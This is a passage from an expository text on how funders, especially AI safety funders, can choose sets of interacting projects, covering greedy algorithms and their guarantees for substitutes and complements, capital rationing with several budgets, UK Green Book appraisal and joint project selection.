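Suppose a funder has chosen a set *S*, and *T* is a larger set that contains all of *S*. Value is *submodular* if a further project *i* never adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one:

*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ≥ *v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T*).

Value is *supermodular* if the inequality is always reversed, so that a project adds at least as much to the larger set as to the smaller one. If the two sides are always equal, the benefit of a set is the sum of its projects' individual benefits.

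Projects have submodular value, the general form of substitutes, when funding one never increases the value another adds, whatever else the funder has already chosen. Independent layers of protection are an example, because each new layer has fewer failures left to stop. Supermodular value is the general form of complements, where funding one project never reduces the value another adds, as with the parts of a single mechanism.

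The words "whatever else the funder has already chosen" matter because the interaction between two projects can depend on which others are funded. If a mechanism needs three parts, any two have an interaction of zero while the third is missing, because they achieve nothing without it. Their interaction becomes positive once the third is in place. A funder who checks pairs in isolation would conclude that these projects don't affect each other.

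### Why recalculating works fairly well for substitutes

Suppose a funder has $50 million and every project costs $10 million. Five testing teams would each remove 10 risk points alone, but they would all find the same flaws, so funding all five would still remove only 10. Five unrelated projects would remove 8 points each. Under the ranking rule, the funder picks the five teams and removes 10 points. Under the greedy rule, the funder picks one team and then, because the other four would add nothing, spends the remaining $40 million on four unrelated projects, removing 42 points in total.

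The greedy rule can still choose the wrong projects. Suppose the funder can afford two projects out of three. Two specialist teams would remove 5 points each without overlapping, and a generalist team would remove 6, made up of 3 from each specialist team's 5. The greedy rule picks the generalist team first. Either specialist team then adds only 2, for a total of 8, while the two specialist teams together would have removed 10.

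If all projects cost the same, the greedy rule achieves at least 63% of the best possible total despite such mistakes. Suppose the funder can afford *k* projects and has chosen some of them. Adding all *k* projects of the best possible set would close the whole gap between the current total and the optimum. Because the projects are substitutes, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of the gap by itself. The greedy rule's next choice closes at least as much. After *k* choices, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the optimum, which is 25% for two projects and approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%, for many. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) credits this guarantee to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978). No method that evaluates a manageable number of sets can guarantee a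 larger share.

### The 0.429 guarantee when costs differ

When costs are unequal, the greedy rule alone guarantees no fixed share of the optimum, for the same reason as in the additive case: a cheap project can use up money that a large one needed. The usual fix is again to take the better of the greedy set and the best single project. This guarantees at least half the optimum when benefits are additive. For substitutes, researchers had tried to find the exact guaranteed share since the 1980s and had narrowed it to between 0.427 and 0.42945. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) proved in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β* that it is about 0.42944.

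In their worst case, scaled here to a budget of $100 million, the best set has three projects and removes 100 risk points. Two large projects each cost about $45.8 million and remove 42.9 points, and a small one costs $8.3 million and removes 14.1. The list also contains a great many cheap fillers, each of which duplicates a small part of these three projects' work but removes slightly more risk per dollar.

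The greedy rule then goes wrong in three stages:

1. It spends about $4.9 million on fillers that duplicate the small project, whose ratio falls from 1.69 points per million dollars to 0.94, level with the large projects.
2. It spends another $40.9 million on fillers that duplicate all three, until their ratios have fallen to 0.62.
3. It buys what is left of the small project. The remaining money is now just short of the price of either large project.

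The greedy set and the best single project each remove 42.9 points, so comparing them doesn't help. This pattern is plausible for a funder with two applications from large institutions and a steady stream of small ones for projects that each do a little of the same work. However, the example also assumes that the list contains nothing else worth funding with the last $45.8 million.

Small changes to the procedure change the guarantee a good deal, as this table shows for substitutes with unequal costs.

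| Procedure | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Greedy rule alone | 0 |
| Greedy rule that stops at the first project that doesn't fit, or the best single project | 0.358 |
| Greedy rule that skips projects that don't fit, or the best single project | 0.429 |
| Greedy rule, also trying the best single addition at every stage | 0.5 |
| Greedy rule run from every starting set of up to two projects | 0.632 |

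The last line comes from *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai, 2021). Earlier proofs required trying every starting set of up to three proposals. With 20 proposals, a funder would run the greedy rule at most 211 times, which takes a computer no noticeable time.

The guarantee also improves when projects are small or overlap only slightly. Baliga and colleagues show that the greedy rule alone guarantees 59% of the optimum if no project costs more than a tenth of the budget, and 53% if none costs more than a quarter. Researchers measure overlap by *curvature*, the largest share of its standalone value that any project loses when the funder also pays for everything else. Yoshida's *Maximizing a Monotone Submodular Function with a Bounded Curvature* (2016) gives a more elaborate method that guarantees as close as desired to 1 − *c*/*e* of the optimum, where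 *c* is the curvature. If no project loses more than a fifth of its value to overlap, that is about 93%.

A published list also has to work for donors with different budgets, who will each follow it from the top until their money runs out. An order that suits a donor with $50 million may begin with projects that are poor choices for one with $1 million. *Ranking with submodular functions on a budget* (Zhang, Tatti and Gionis, 2022) studies how to choose one order for many budgets. A greedy order achieves at least half of what the best single order could when costs are equal, and a different method guarantees close to a quarter when they are not.

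### Why no guarantee exists for complements

Suppose a funder has $100 million and twelve projects to choose from. Ten are small and unrelated to any other project. The other two are a testing laboratory and an enforcement office that would act on the laboratory's results.

| Option | Cost | Risk points | Risk points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of ten small projects | $10 million | 0.5 | 0.05 |
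| Laboratory alone | $50 million | 1 | 0.02 |
| Enforcement office alone | $50 million | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratory and office together | $100 million | 10 | 0.10 |

Recalculating after each purchase changes nothing, so the greedy rule selects all ten small projects, which together remove 5 points. Buying the laboratory and the office instead would have removed 10 points.

If the pair together removed 1,000 points, the greedy rule would still select the small projects and remove 5 points, or 0.5% of the optimum. Under this rule, the office is never evaluated with the laboratory already in place, so their joint value does not affect the selection. Raising that value further can bring the greedy rule's share of the optimum arbitrarily close to zero.

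Adding the best single project doesn't help, because that is the laboratory, worth 1 point. Trying the best single addition at every stage doesn't help either, because the most it gets with the laboratory is 3.5 points, when combined with five small projects.

The argument for substitutes fails here because it requires some project in the best set to close a fair share of the gap. At the start the gap is 1,000 points, but the laboratory closes only 1 and the office none. Equal costs wouldn't restore the guarantee. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Supermodular Maximization with Cardinality Constraints* that choosing one item at a time can be arbitrarily bad even with only four items, equal costs and no interactions beyond pairs.

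The greedy rule still offers some guarantee if every project is worth a reasonable amount alone. In *Greed is Still Good*, Bai and Bilmes (2018) compare each project's standalone value with the value it adds when the funder already has everything else. If the ratio of standalone to added value is at least 60% for every project, the greedy rule secures at least 60% of the optimum when costs are equal. The ratio is at most 25% for an evaluation team worth 2 points alone and 8 once an enforcement office exists, and it is zero for the enforcement office in the table.

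### Remedies and where they fail

A funder can force each project in turn into the set and use the greedy rule to spend the rest of the budget. If the funder starts with the laboratory, the office adds 9 points for $50 million, or 0.18 per million, which is well above what the small projects offer. Twelve runs are enough to find the best set.

This fails for mechanisms with more parts. Suppose four $25 million projects achieve nothing unless the funder pays for all four. If the greedy rule starts with one or two of them, adding another gains nothing, so it picks the small projects instead. If it starts with three, it finds the fourth. In general, the rule can find a mechanism when it starts with all but one of the parts. With 20 proposals, a computer can easily search all 1,140 triples, but the search requires an estimate of what each combination is worth.

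The funder can also start with all the projects and repeatedly drop the one whose removal loses the least value per dollar. Chen and colleagues call this greedy peeling. In the example, dropping a small project loses 0.05 points per million dollars, while dropping the office loses 0.18 and dropping the laboratory 0.20. The funder ends up dropping all the small projects, which leaves the best set.

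Peeling fails when a project looks valuable only because of partners that the funder can't afford to keep. Suppose the ten small projects are replaced by a network of twenty, also at $10 million each, in which every pair removes 0.1 points and no project achieves anything alone. The laboratory and office now remove 8 points together and nothing separately. With everything on the list in place, each network project adds 1.9 points per $10 million, and the laboratory adds only 1.6. Peeling therefore drops the laboratory first, then the office, which is worthless without it. The funder then has to cut the network to ten projects, which remove only 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues prove that, when projects have equal costs and complement each other in pairs, peeling's worst possible shortfall grows in proportion to the number of projects on the list divided by the number the funder can afford.

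**Treating bundles as options.** If the laboratory and office go on the list as one option, a *bundle*, its ratio is 0.10 and the greedy rule picks it first. Comparing the greedy result with the best single option also becomes useful again. Suppose one of the small projects would remove 1.1 points, for a ratio of 0.11. The greedy rule picks that project first, which leaves too little money for the bundle, and the total falls to 5.6 points. The bundle alone removes 10, so the comparison brings the total back to 10.

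Feldman and Izsak (2014) turn this into a general rule in *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree*. At each step, the funder considers each project with every possible selection of its partners, the projects that could raise its value. If no project has more than *d* partners and costs are equal, the rule achieves at least 1 − *e*^(−1/(*d* + 1)) of the optimal value. That is 63% with no partners, 39% with one, 22% with three and 15% with five. Each extra partner doubles the number of bundles to consider for a project.

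So bundling works best for two projects that depend mainly on each other, and worst for a project that affects the value of many others. An enforcement office, for example, might make every evaluator, auditor and chip register more valuable. With a dozen such partners, it could be part of thousands of possible bundles. Bundles can also overlap. If the funder has already bought the laboratory in one bundle, a second bundle that includes it should cost only the price of the other projects. An applicant who knows that the funder accepts bundles has a reason to attach a weak project to a strong one, so the funder should check what the bundle would achieve without each project.

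**The quadratic knapsack.** This version of the knapsack problem adds a term for every pair. If *b*ᵢ is a project's standalone value and *q*ᵢⱼ is the interaction between projects *i* and *j*, the funder maximises

the sum of *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over all projects + the sum of *q*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ over all pairs,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 for a chosen project and 0 otherwise. The pair term counts only if the funder chooses both projects. In the example, the laboratory has a standalone value of 1, the office 0, and their interaction is 9.

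The formula leaves out interactions among three or more projects. It gives a value of zero to a mechanism with three necessary parts, because every standalone value and every pairwise interaction is zero. For substitutes, it subtracts the same overlap several times. For the independent layers that each stop half of the failures in a 10% risk, every pair has an interaction of −2.5 percentage points.

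| Number of layers | Percentage points removed | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 5 |
| 5 | 9.69 | 0 |

The quadratic estimate implies that adding a fourth layer does harm and that five layers together have no value. A funder with several projects of the same kind shouldn't use this estimate without correcting for interactions among three or more projects.

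The funder can solve the problem with integer programming by adding a variable *y* for each interaction. For the laboratory and office, two constraints keep *y* at or below each project's *x*, so *y* can be 1 only if the funder chooses both. The solver then maximises a sum that includes 9*y*. A negative interaction needs a further constraint that forces *y* to 1 when both projects are in the set, because the solver would otherwise leave it at 0 to get a higher total. A three-part mechanism needs one *y* and three constraints.

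Given enough time, the solver finds the exact optimum. It may be too slow for a long list with thousands of interactions, and it doesn't account for interactions the funder left out.

### When substitutes and complements appear together

Real lists usually contain both. Two routes to preventing a catastrophe are substitutes for each other, while the parts within each route are complements. Bai and Bilmes study values that they can split into a submodular part and a supermodular part. Each part has a curvature between 0 and 1. For the submodular part, *κ* is the largest share of standalone value that a project loses to overlap. For the supermodular part, *μ* is the largest share of a project's eventual contribution that is missing when it stands alone. With equal costs, the greedy rule secures at least

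(1/*κ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(1 − *μ*)*κ*))

of the optimum. If *κ* is 0.5 and *μ* is 0.4, this is about 52%. As *μ* approaches 1 the guarantee falls to zero, however mild the overlap. They also prove that no fast method can in general guarantee more than 1 − *μ*, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check). In their experiments on functions built to be difficult, with 20 items and room for ten, the greedy rule never did more than 0.19 of the optimum better than its guarantee.

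Some values can't be split in this way. For those, researchers use the *submodularity ratio* *γ*. They divide the sum of what several projects would each add separately by what the projects would add together, and *γ* is the lowest such ratio, capped at 1. In the laboratory and office example, the two projects add a total of 1 point separately and 10 together, so *γ* is at most 0.1. If their joint value were 1,000, *γ* would be at most 0.001. When projects have equal costs, the greedy rule secures at least 1 − *e*^(−*γ*) of the best possible value, which is 39% if *γ* is 0.5. According to *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026), almost all work on the ratio assumes a limit on the number of items, so it is of little use to a funder whose projects cost very different amounts.

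### Costs that interact

Projects can also change each other's costs. Suppose two evaluation organisations would cost $10 million each alone but $23 million together, because they would hire from the same few specialists and bid up salaries. Srivastava and Teng (2026), in *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint*, study projects that cost more together than separately. They show that, even if benefits simply add up, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum, again assuming P ≠ NP.

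They do obtain a guarantee when the extra cost is limited, but only by letting the greedy rule overspend. If the cost of a set grows with the square of the number of projects in it, the rule achieves at least 28% of the optimum but may spend up to four times the budget, so the guarantee is of little use to a funder with a fixed budget.

Shared costs, by contrast, make projects cheaper to fund together than separately. Suppose two teams each need $10 million of their own and a $20 million secure computing facility. Funding one team costs $30 million, but funding both costs only $40 million if they share the facility. A funder can treat this as an ordinary case of complements by listing the facility as a separate project with no value of its own, and each team as a project that achieves nothing without it.

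### Why the general problem is hard

Complements are difficult to choose mainly because of the budget. Without one, a funder would pay for every project that does no harm. *Budget and Profit Approximations for Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2025) notes that supermodular value is easy to maximise without a constraint, so a computer can quickly find the best set even if the funder subtracts a price from each project's value for every dollar it uses. At a price of 0.08 points per million dollars, for example, the laboratory and office are worth buying together, but the small projects aren't worth buying. However, the funder can't always find a price at which the best set costs exactly what it has to spend. The best set may cost $60 million at one price and $140 million at a slightly lower one.

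Computer scientists study the difficulty through the *densest k-subgraph problem*. Each project is a dot, and a line joins two dots if those projects together would remove 1 risk point. No project achieves anything alone, and all cost the same. The funder can afford *k* projects and wants the *k* dots with the most lines among them. Taylor (2015) points out in *Approximation of the Quadratic Knapsack Problem* that this is a special case of the quadratic knapsack, so the quadratic knapsack is at least as hard.

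The problem is hard because counting each project's lines may not reveal the best group. If there are 40 projects and money for ten, ten of them might have all 45 possible lines between them. Other projects might each have as many lines as each of these ten, but scattered across the list.

The best general method, from *Detecting High Log-Densities* (2010), can fall short of the optimum by a factor of about *n*^(1/4) for *n* projects. Ignoring constants, that is a factor of 10 for 10,000 projects. Taylor uses it to build a method for the quadratic knapsack with a factor of about *n*^(2/5), and notes that no such guarantee is possible if pairs of projects can interact negatively. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Manurangsi that no fast method for the densest subgraph can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption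 than P ≠ NP. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had derived a limit of this kind from P ≠ NP alone.

Feldman and Izsak give a simpler example of what can go wrong when projects can interact in any way. Suppose a funder can afford exactly half the projects on a list, and every affordable set is worthless except for one, which is worth 1. Checking the other sets gives no clue about which one it is, so the funder has to try them all. With 20 projects, there are 184,756 sets of ten.

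### The burden of estimating interactions

Neither kind of difficulty matters much to a funder with a short list. A computer can check all of the roughly one million sets that can be formed from 20 proposals, whatever mixture of substitutes, complements and shared costs they contain. Even the 40-project example has only about 850 million sets of ten. Hardness results describe how the work grows as lists get longer, and an AI safety funder rarely has hundreds of large proposals to consider at once.

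The computer can do this only if someone supplies *v*(*S*). An analyst who spent ten minutes on each combination would need about 32 hours for the 190 pairs among 20 proposals, and another 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, for the 1,140 triples. Ten minutes is also very little time to judge how an interpretability programme, an auditor and a chip register would affect each other.

A funder can cut the work by estimating two figures for each project: what it would add alone, and what it would add if the funder had already paid for everything else. For 20 proposals, that makes 41 figures, including the total for the full list. If the two figures differ for only six projects, the funder can concentrate on the 15 pairs and 20 triples among them. This check can miss a project with one strong substitute and one strong complement, because the two effects may cancel out. The questions about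 layers and parts help to find such cases.

Splitting the list into groups that don't affect each other helps even more. If 20 proposals fall into five groups of four, the funder needs the value of 15 combinations in each group, 75 in all. It then picks one of the 16 ways to fund each group, including not funding it at all. The dynamic programming table for the ordinary knapsack problem still gives the exact optimum, with groups in place of single projects.

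A model of the mechanism can reduce the work further. The analyst estimates how much each grant would raise the chance that a particular part works, then multiplies probabilities to get a value for every set, including interactions among three or more projects. The results then depend on whether the model has the right structure. If the analyst mistakes a layer for a part, the calculation will treat a substitute as a complement.

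Guessing every interaction separately can be worse than leaving most of them out. A set of ten projects contains 45 pairs. If each estimated interaction has an independent error of typically 0.2 points, the set's total will typically be off by about 1.3 points. A search through a million sets also tends to pick one whose value these errors have inflated. To limit this, a funder can set an interaction to zero unless someone can explain how one project would change what the other achieves. It can then compare the best few sets directly, looking only at the projects they don't share.

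## Several budgets and joint appraisal in public and corporate investment

Companies and governments have chosen among large, connected projects for far longer than AI safety funders have, and they often face several limits at once. A company may have enough cash to start five factories this year but not to finish them next year. A hospital may have the money for an operation but no surgeon free to perform it.

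### Budgets in several years

In *Three Problems in Rationing Capital*, Lorie and Savage (1955) considered a company that must choose among investments whose costs fall in more than one year. Their example has nine investments and a budget of 50 in the first year and 20 in the second. Net value is what an investment returns minus what it costs, in today's money. The text below the table explains the last column.

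| Investment | First-year cost | Second-year cost | Net value | Net value after charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 14 | 7 |
| B | 54 | 7 | 17 | −8 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 17 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 15 | 11 |
| E | 30 | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| G | 48 | 4 | 14 | −6 |
| H | 36 | 3 | 10 | −5 |
| I | 18 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

A manager who ranks by net value per unit of first-year cost picks C, D, F and E. Together they use 48 of the 50 available in the first year, but they need 49 in the second year, when only 20 is available.

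Lorie and Savage proposed charging each investment for the money it uses, at a separate price for each year. The manager accepts every investment that still has positive value after the charges, then adjusts the prices by trial and error until the accepted set fits both budgets. The last column uses prices of 1/3 for first-year money and 1 for second-year money. At these prices, the manager accepts A, C, D, F and I, which cost 48 in the first year and 20 in the second and have a total net value of 70.

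The prices also show that no affordable set is better. After charges, no set can be worth more than 34, the sum of the positive numbers in the last column. The charges on an affordable set total at most 50/3 + 20, or about 36.7, so its net value is at most about 34 + 36.7 = 70.7. Every net value in the table is a whole number, so the maximum is 70.

Trial and error can fail because, for some lists of projects that must be funded whole, no prices pick out the best set. *Mathematical Programming and the Analysis of Capital Budgeting Problems* (Weingartner, 1963) replaced trial and error with linear programming. The company maximises total value as in the knapsack problem, but with a separate spending limit for each year. The share of project *j* that it funds, *x*ⱼ, can be anything from 0 to 1. At least one best plan has no more partly funded projects than there are budgets. With one budget,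 this is Weinstein and Zeckhauser's result of a single project at the cutoff. For the nine investments, the best plan funds A, C, D and I in full, 97% of F and 4.5% of G, for a total value of 70.3.

If projects are indivisible, the company requires each *x*ⱼ to be 0 or 1. This also let Weingartner write dependencies between projects as constraints. If two projects exclude each other, *x*₁ + *x*₂ can't exceed 1. If the second needs the first, *x*₂ can't exceed *x*₁. For projects that change each other's value when neither needs the other, Weingartner (1966), in *Capital Budgeting of Interrelated Projects*, described listing the pair as a third option and letting the company choose at most one of the three.

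### Money and staff time

The same method works for budgets in different units. For example, a funder might have $10 million and 1,000 hours of staff time to vet and manage grants.

| Project | Cost | Staff hours | Risk points | Points per $1 million | Points per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grants | $2 million | 600 | 8 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| Computing centre | $7 million | 200 | 9 | 1.29 | 4.50 |
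| Evaluation team | $5 million | 500 | 12 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Standards office | $4 million | 400 | 9 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Ranked per dollar, the small grants come first. Adding the evaluation team would take the total to 1,100 hours, so the funder skips it and adds the standards office. Together, the grants and the office remove 17 points. Ranked per hour, the computing centre comes first. The funder then cannot afford the evaluation team or the standards office, so it adds the small grants, and this set also removes 17 points. The best set is the evaluation team and the standards office, which together remove 21 points, although neither is first on either list.

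A *shadow price* is the amount by which the best possible total would rise with one more unit of a budget. With only one budget, it is Weinstein and Zeckhauser's critical ratio. If the funder could fund fractions of these projects, the shadow prices would be 1 point per $1 million and 1 point per 100 hours. At those prices, the small grants use 2 points' worth of money and 6 points' worth of time, which equals the 8 points they bring. The computing centre also brings as many points as its resources are worth. The evaluation team brings 12 points for 10 points' worth of resources, and the standards office 9 for 8, so these two rank first for funding.

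Shadow prices can also help a funder decide which budget to enlarge. Here, 100 hours are worth as much as $1 million, but hiring someone to work 100 hours costs far less. Staff time also limits AI safety grantmaking, so the same comparison is useful there.

However, shadow prices can be misleading when projects are indivisible. In this example, extra money alone can't raise the total above 21 points, because every better set needs at least 1,100 hours. Another 100 hours alone wouldn't help either. But $6 million and 100 hours together would let the funder add the computing centre and gain 9 points, 2 more than the shadow prices predict. A funder with large projects should therefore rerun the calculation with each budget raised separately and with both raised together.

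Health economists face this problem when nurses or surgeons are scarce. *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* (van Baal, Morton and Severens, 2018) shows that the usual cost-effectiveness ranking then leads to poor decisions, but that analysts can correct it by giving more weight to the cost of the scarce input. The paper applies this method to a surgical robot and to eye care in Zambia.

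Suppose an operation costs £3,000, including 20 hours of nursing at £30 an hour. If an hour of nursing would be worth £90 elsewhere in the hospital, the operation's true cost is £4,200. A drug that costs £4,000 and needs no nursing is then the cheaper treatment, although its price is higher. The adjustment requires a good estimate of the £90, the shadow price of an hour of nursing, which changes when the hospital hires more nurses.

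In *Mathematical programming for the efficient allocation of health care resources*, Stinnett and Paltiel (1996) took a more general approach, using a single mathematical programme that can include indivisible treatments, returns that vary with scale, and treatments that affect each other.

### What companies do

Few companies rank investments by value per dollar. In *The theory and practice of corporate finance*, Graham and Harvey (2001) surveyed 392 chief financial officers. About three quarters always or almost always calculated net present value, which is discounted returns minus costs. About 12% used the profitability index, the corporate version of a benefit-cost ratio, as often.

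This is weak evidence against using ratios for a philanthropic funder. A company that can borrow should accept every independent project that returns more than it costs, so it doesn't need to rank them. In *Capital Rationing* (1977), Weingartner argued that companies' spending limits are mostly self-imposed. A foundation that can't borrow against reduced risk faces a real budget limit, as in Lorie and Savage's example.

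The drug company SmithKline Beecham used a method that a funder could copy more directly. *How SmithKline Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* (Sharpe and Keelin, 1998) reports that the company stopped asking each development team for a single plan and required four: the current plan, a larger one, a smaller one, and one that ended the project while saving as much of its value as possible. The company then chose among these versions across all its projects. It estimated that the new portfolio was worth 30% more than the old one for the same money, and that the return on additional investment had risen from 5:1 to 15:1. It then increased development spending by more than half.

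These forecasts suggest how much a portfolio can lose when each applicant proposes only one size of project. They are the company's own, so they don't show that the drugs earned more.

### The benefit-cost ratio in British government

British officials appraise public spending under the Green Book, the finance ministry's guidance on comparing ways to meet a government objective. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* defines two main measures. *Net present social value* is the benefits to society minus the costs, after discounting later years. The *benefit-cost ratio* is the same benefits divided by the same costs.

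The benefit-cost ratio and net value can favour different options. Suppose a small station upgrade costs £10 million and produces £30 million in benefits, while a large one costs £100 million and produces £150 million. The small upgrade has the higher ratio, 3 against 1.5, but the large one has the higher net value, £50 million against £20 million. To choose between them, an official needs to know what the extra £90 million would achieve elsewhere. Spent on the large upgrade, it adds £120 million in benefits, or £1.33 per pound, so the small upgrade is better if other projects return £2 per pound.

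A benefit-cost ratio can also mislead a department because it divides by all costs to society, while the department's budget limits only public spending. Suppose one project costs the government £20 million and businesses £30 million, and brings £90 million in benefits, for a ratio of 1.8. A second costs the government £40 million, has no private costs, and brings £88 million in benefits, for a ratio of 2.2. HM Treasury offers another measure for such cases, the return on public sector cost, which subtracts private costs from benefits and divides the result by public cost. On that measure, the first project scores 3 and the second still scores 2.2, so the first ranks higher.

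The benefit-cost ratio even depends on whether an analyst counts a harm as a cost or as a reduction in benefits. If a project with £100 million in benefits and £50 million in costs also causes £10 million of damage from carbon emissions, the analyst can add the damage to the costs, for a ratio of 1.67, or subtract it from the benefits, for a ratio of 1.8. Net present social value is £40 million either way.

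Local and regional leaders had complained for years that benefit-cost ratios had too much influence on decisions. Some bodies would fund a project only if its ratio was above a threshold such as 1 or 2. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* reports complaints that these thresholds became targets, so officials spent too much effort finding benefits they could express in money. It also reports that the guidance worked less well for *transformational* projects, which aim to change how a whole area develops, than for small changes. Stakeholders said transport and housing projects often reinforce each other, but separate appraisals could miss this. The review found no conclusive evidence that the method itself favoured London and the south-east.

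The February 2026 edition tells officials not to use ratio thresholds. A project with a ratio below 1 may still be worth funding if it has large benefits that nobody can price, though officials should scrutinise low-ratio projects closely. They may use the ratio to make an initial ranking of options with the same objective, but not to compare proposals with different objectives.

That last rule doesn't cover how to divide money between, say, a hospital and a railway. HM Treasury leaves that decision to ministers, who may also weigh political considerations. An AI safety funder can't avoid such comparisons as easily if its proposals all aim to reduce the same risk.

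HM Treasury's guidance illustrates projects that need each other with a railway extension made up of stations, track and signals. The signals have no value without the rest, and the guidance advises against giving them an invented share of the railway's benefits. It says officials should appraise the railway as a whole, then look for the best way to provide the signals. Similarly, they should not divide the value of a transformational portfolio among its parts, but anyone who expects a tipping point must state the assumptions and support them with evidence.

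The order of these decisions matters because the guidance also tells officials to ignore money already spent. Suppose the track and stations cost £80 million, the signals cost £20 million, and the finished railway brings benefits of £60 million. The railway as a whole loses £40 million. But once the government has built the track and stations, spending £20 million on the signals brings £60 million in benefits, a benefit-cost ratio of 3. Both calculations are correct, so officials have reason to reject the railway only before they sign the first contract.

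### Place-based business cases

The 2025 review's main remedy for missed interactions is the *place-based business case*, in which officials set objectives for a town or region and jointly appraise the projects needed to reach them, such as housing, transport and training. Each project still needs its own business case, but officials judge the project by its contribution to the place's objectives. The joint case also describes what would happen there without any new projects.

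The government announced four trial sites in October 2025. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026), a progress report from June 2026, describes their work as follows.

| Site | Work under way |
|---|---|
| Liverpool | Making a case for public investment in Liverpool Central that would attract private money and speed up housebuilding |
| Birmingham | Coordinating investment in health, housing and skills in the east of the city |
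| Port Talbot | Identifying the structural barriers to growth and how to remove them |
| Plymouth | Getting more local benefit from the government's defence investments |

According to the progress report, the trials led to earlier and more sustained collaboration between organisations. Its account of the four sites gives no costs, estimated benefits or examples of joint appraisal leading officials to choose different projects. Eight months was probably too short to produce that evidence, but without it the trials can't yet show whether joint appraisal leads to better sets of projects.

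Joint appraisal has since moved from trial to general guidance. The February Green Book added little on the subject, according to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*. In October, HM Treasury's *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up* (2026) said that officials were still considering housing and transport schemes separately and that updated guidance would support place-based cases. The new guidance came out on 28 October with the other documents in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026 in full* (2026).

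The government has also cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. A benefit of £1 million in 30 years has a present value of £412,000 at the new rate, up from £356,000 at the old one. The cut raises the scores of projects with distant benefits, whether or not they depend on other projects.

Many of the bodies that will write these cases have too few people to do it. In *Place-based Business Case and Economic Appraisal*, Pugh surveyed 88 officers from 57 strategic authorities, the regional bodies that are taking on more investment decisions. 62% said their organisation had little or no dedicated appraisal expertise, and more than three quarters had never held the standard Green Book qualification. *Beyond Training* (Pugh, 2026) reports that 62% called resourcing a bottleneck in producing business cases. For joint appraisal, these officers would also have to estimate interactions.

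### The case for keeping ratios

Ratios are useful partly because they are hard to dispute. A sponsor can call almost any project strategic or transformational, but if its ratio is 0.4, the sponsor has to explain what the other benefits are and whether they could plausibly be large enough to make up the shortfall.

There is some evidence that using benefit-cost ratios improves projects as well as helping to select them. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015), in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, compared road planning in Sweden and Norway. In Sweden, the ratios strongly affected which projects civil servants chose, and planners seemed to work harder to get more benefit for the money. In Norway, the ratios had no apparent effect on selection. A comparison of two countries can't prove that the ratios caused the extra effort, but the explanation is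 plausible, because a planner whose project will be ranked has a reason to cut its cost.

A bundle weakens this incentive because a good average can hide a poor project. Suppose a sponsor asks for $60 million for four projects that together remove 24 risk points, or 0.40 per million dollars. The funder's other options return 0.30 per million, so the bundle looks worth funding. In the *removal test*, the funder takes out each project in turn and estimates what the rest would achieve.

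| Project removed | Cost | Points left | Points lost | Points lost per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | $20 million | 4 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Enforcement office | $15 million | 6 | 18 | 1.20 |
| Shared database | $10 million | 19 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Conference series | $15 million | 23 | 1 | 0.07 |

The conference series fails. Without it, the bundle costs $45 million and removes 23 points. Spending the other $15 million elsewhere removes another 4.5 points, which raises the total from 24 to 27.5.

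The losses in the table add up to 44 points, although the whole bundle removes only 24, because the laboratory and the office each get credit for results that need both. The removal test shows whether a project belongs in the bundle, but the losses can't be used as shares of the total. HM Treasury advises against giving the signals a share of the railway's benefits for the same reason.

Testing projects for removal one at a time can go wrong in two ways. If a bundle contains two databases that do the same job, removing either one loses nothing, and a careless funder might cut both. The funder should therefore recalculate after each removal before considering the next. The opposite error is to keep two projects that each look worthwhile only because the other is funded. Suppose two $10 million projects add 4 points together and nothing separately. Removing either loses 0.40 points per million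 dollars saved, so each passes. Removing both loses 4 points and saves $20 million, only 0.20 points per million, so the pair should go. A funder needs to test such pairs as well as single projects. A bundle of six has only 63 possible removals, including removing everything.

Since interactions are hard to estimate, it helps to calculate a *switching value*, the value an estimate would have to take for the decision to change. The Green Book requires switching values for the preferred option. In the example, the database costs $10 million, which would remove 3 points if spent elsewhere, so the switching value is 3. The funder estimates that removing the database would lose 5 points, so it should keep the database unless it thinks the true loss could well be below 3. This is easier to judge than the exact loss.

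The Green Book's standard shortlist includes a rough version of the removal test. Besides the preferred way forward, the shortlist normally has a "do minimum" option that only just meets the objectives, so officials can see whether the extras are worth their cost. This works only if someone other than the sponsor decides what the minimum is, because a sponsor who wants the conference series will say that the objectives require it.

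### Measured gains from choosing sets

Conservation planners have compared rankings with joint selection on real lists of projects. In *Benefits of integrating complementarity into priority threat management*, Chadès and colleagues (2015) studied 17 strategies for protecting 53 species in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The strategies included managing fire, controlling grazing livestock and creating sanctuaries. In a three-day workshop, 49 experts and stakeholders estimated each strategy's cost and how much it would improve each species' chance of survival.

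The researchers then looked for the cheapest way to give every species a better than 50% chance of persisting for 20 years. A set of three strategies, chosen together, achieved this for $4.7 million a year, while choosing strategies in order of cost-effectiveness took $9.71 million a year.

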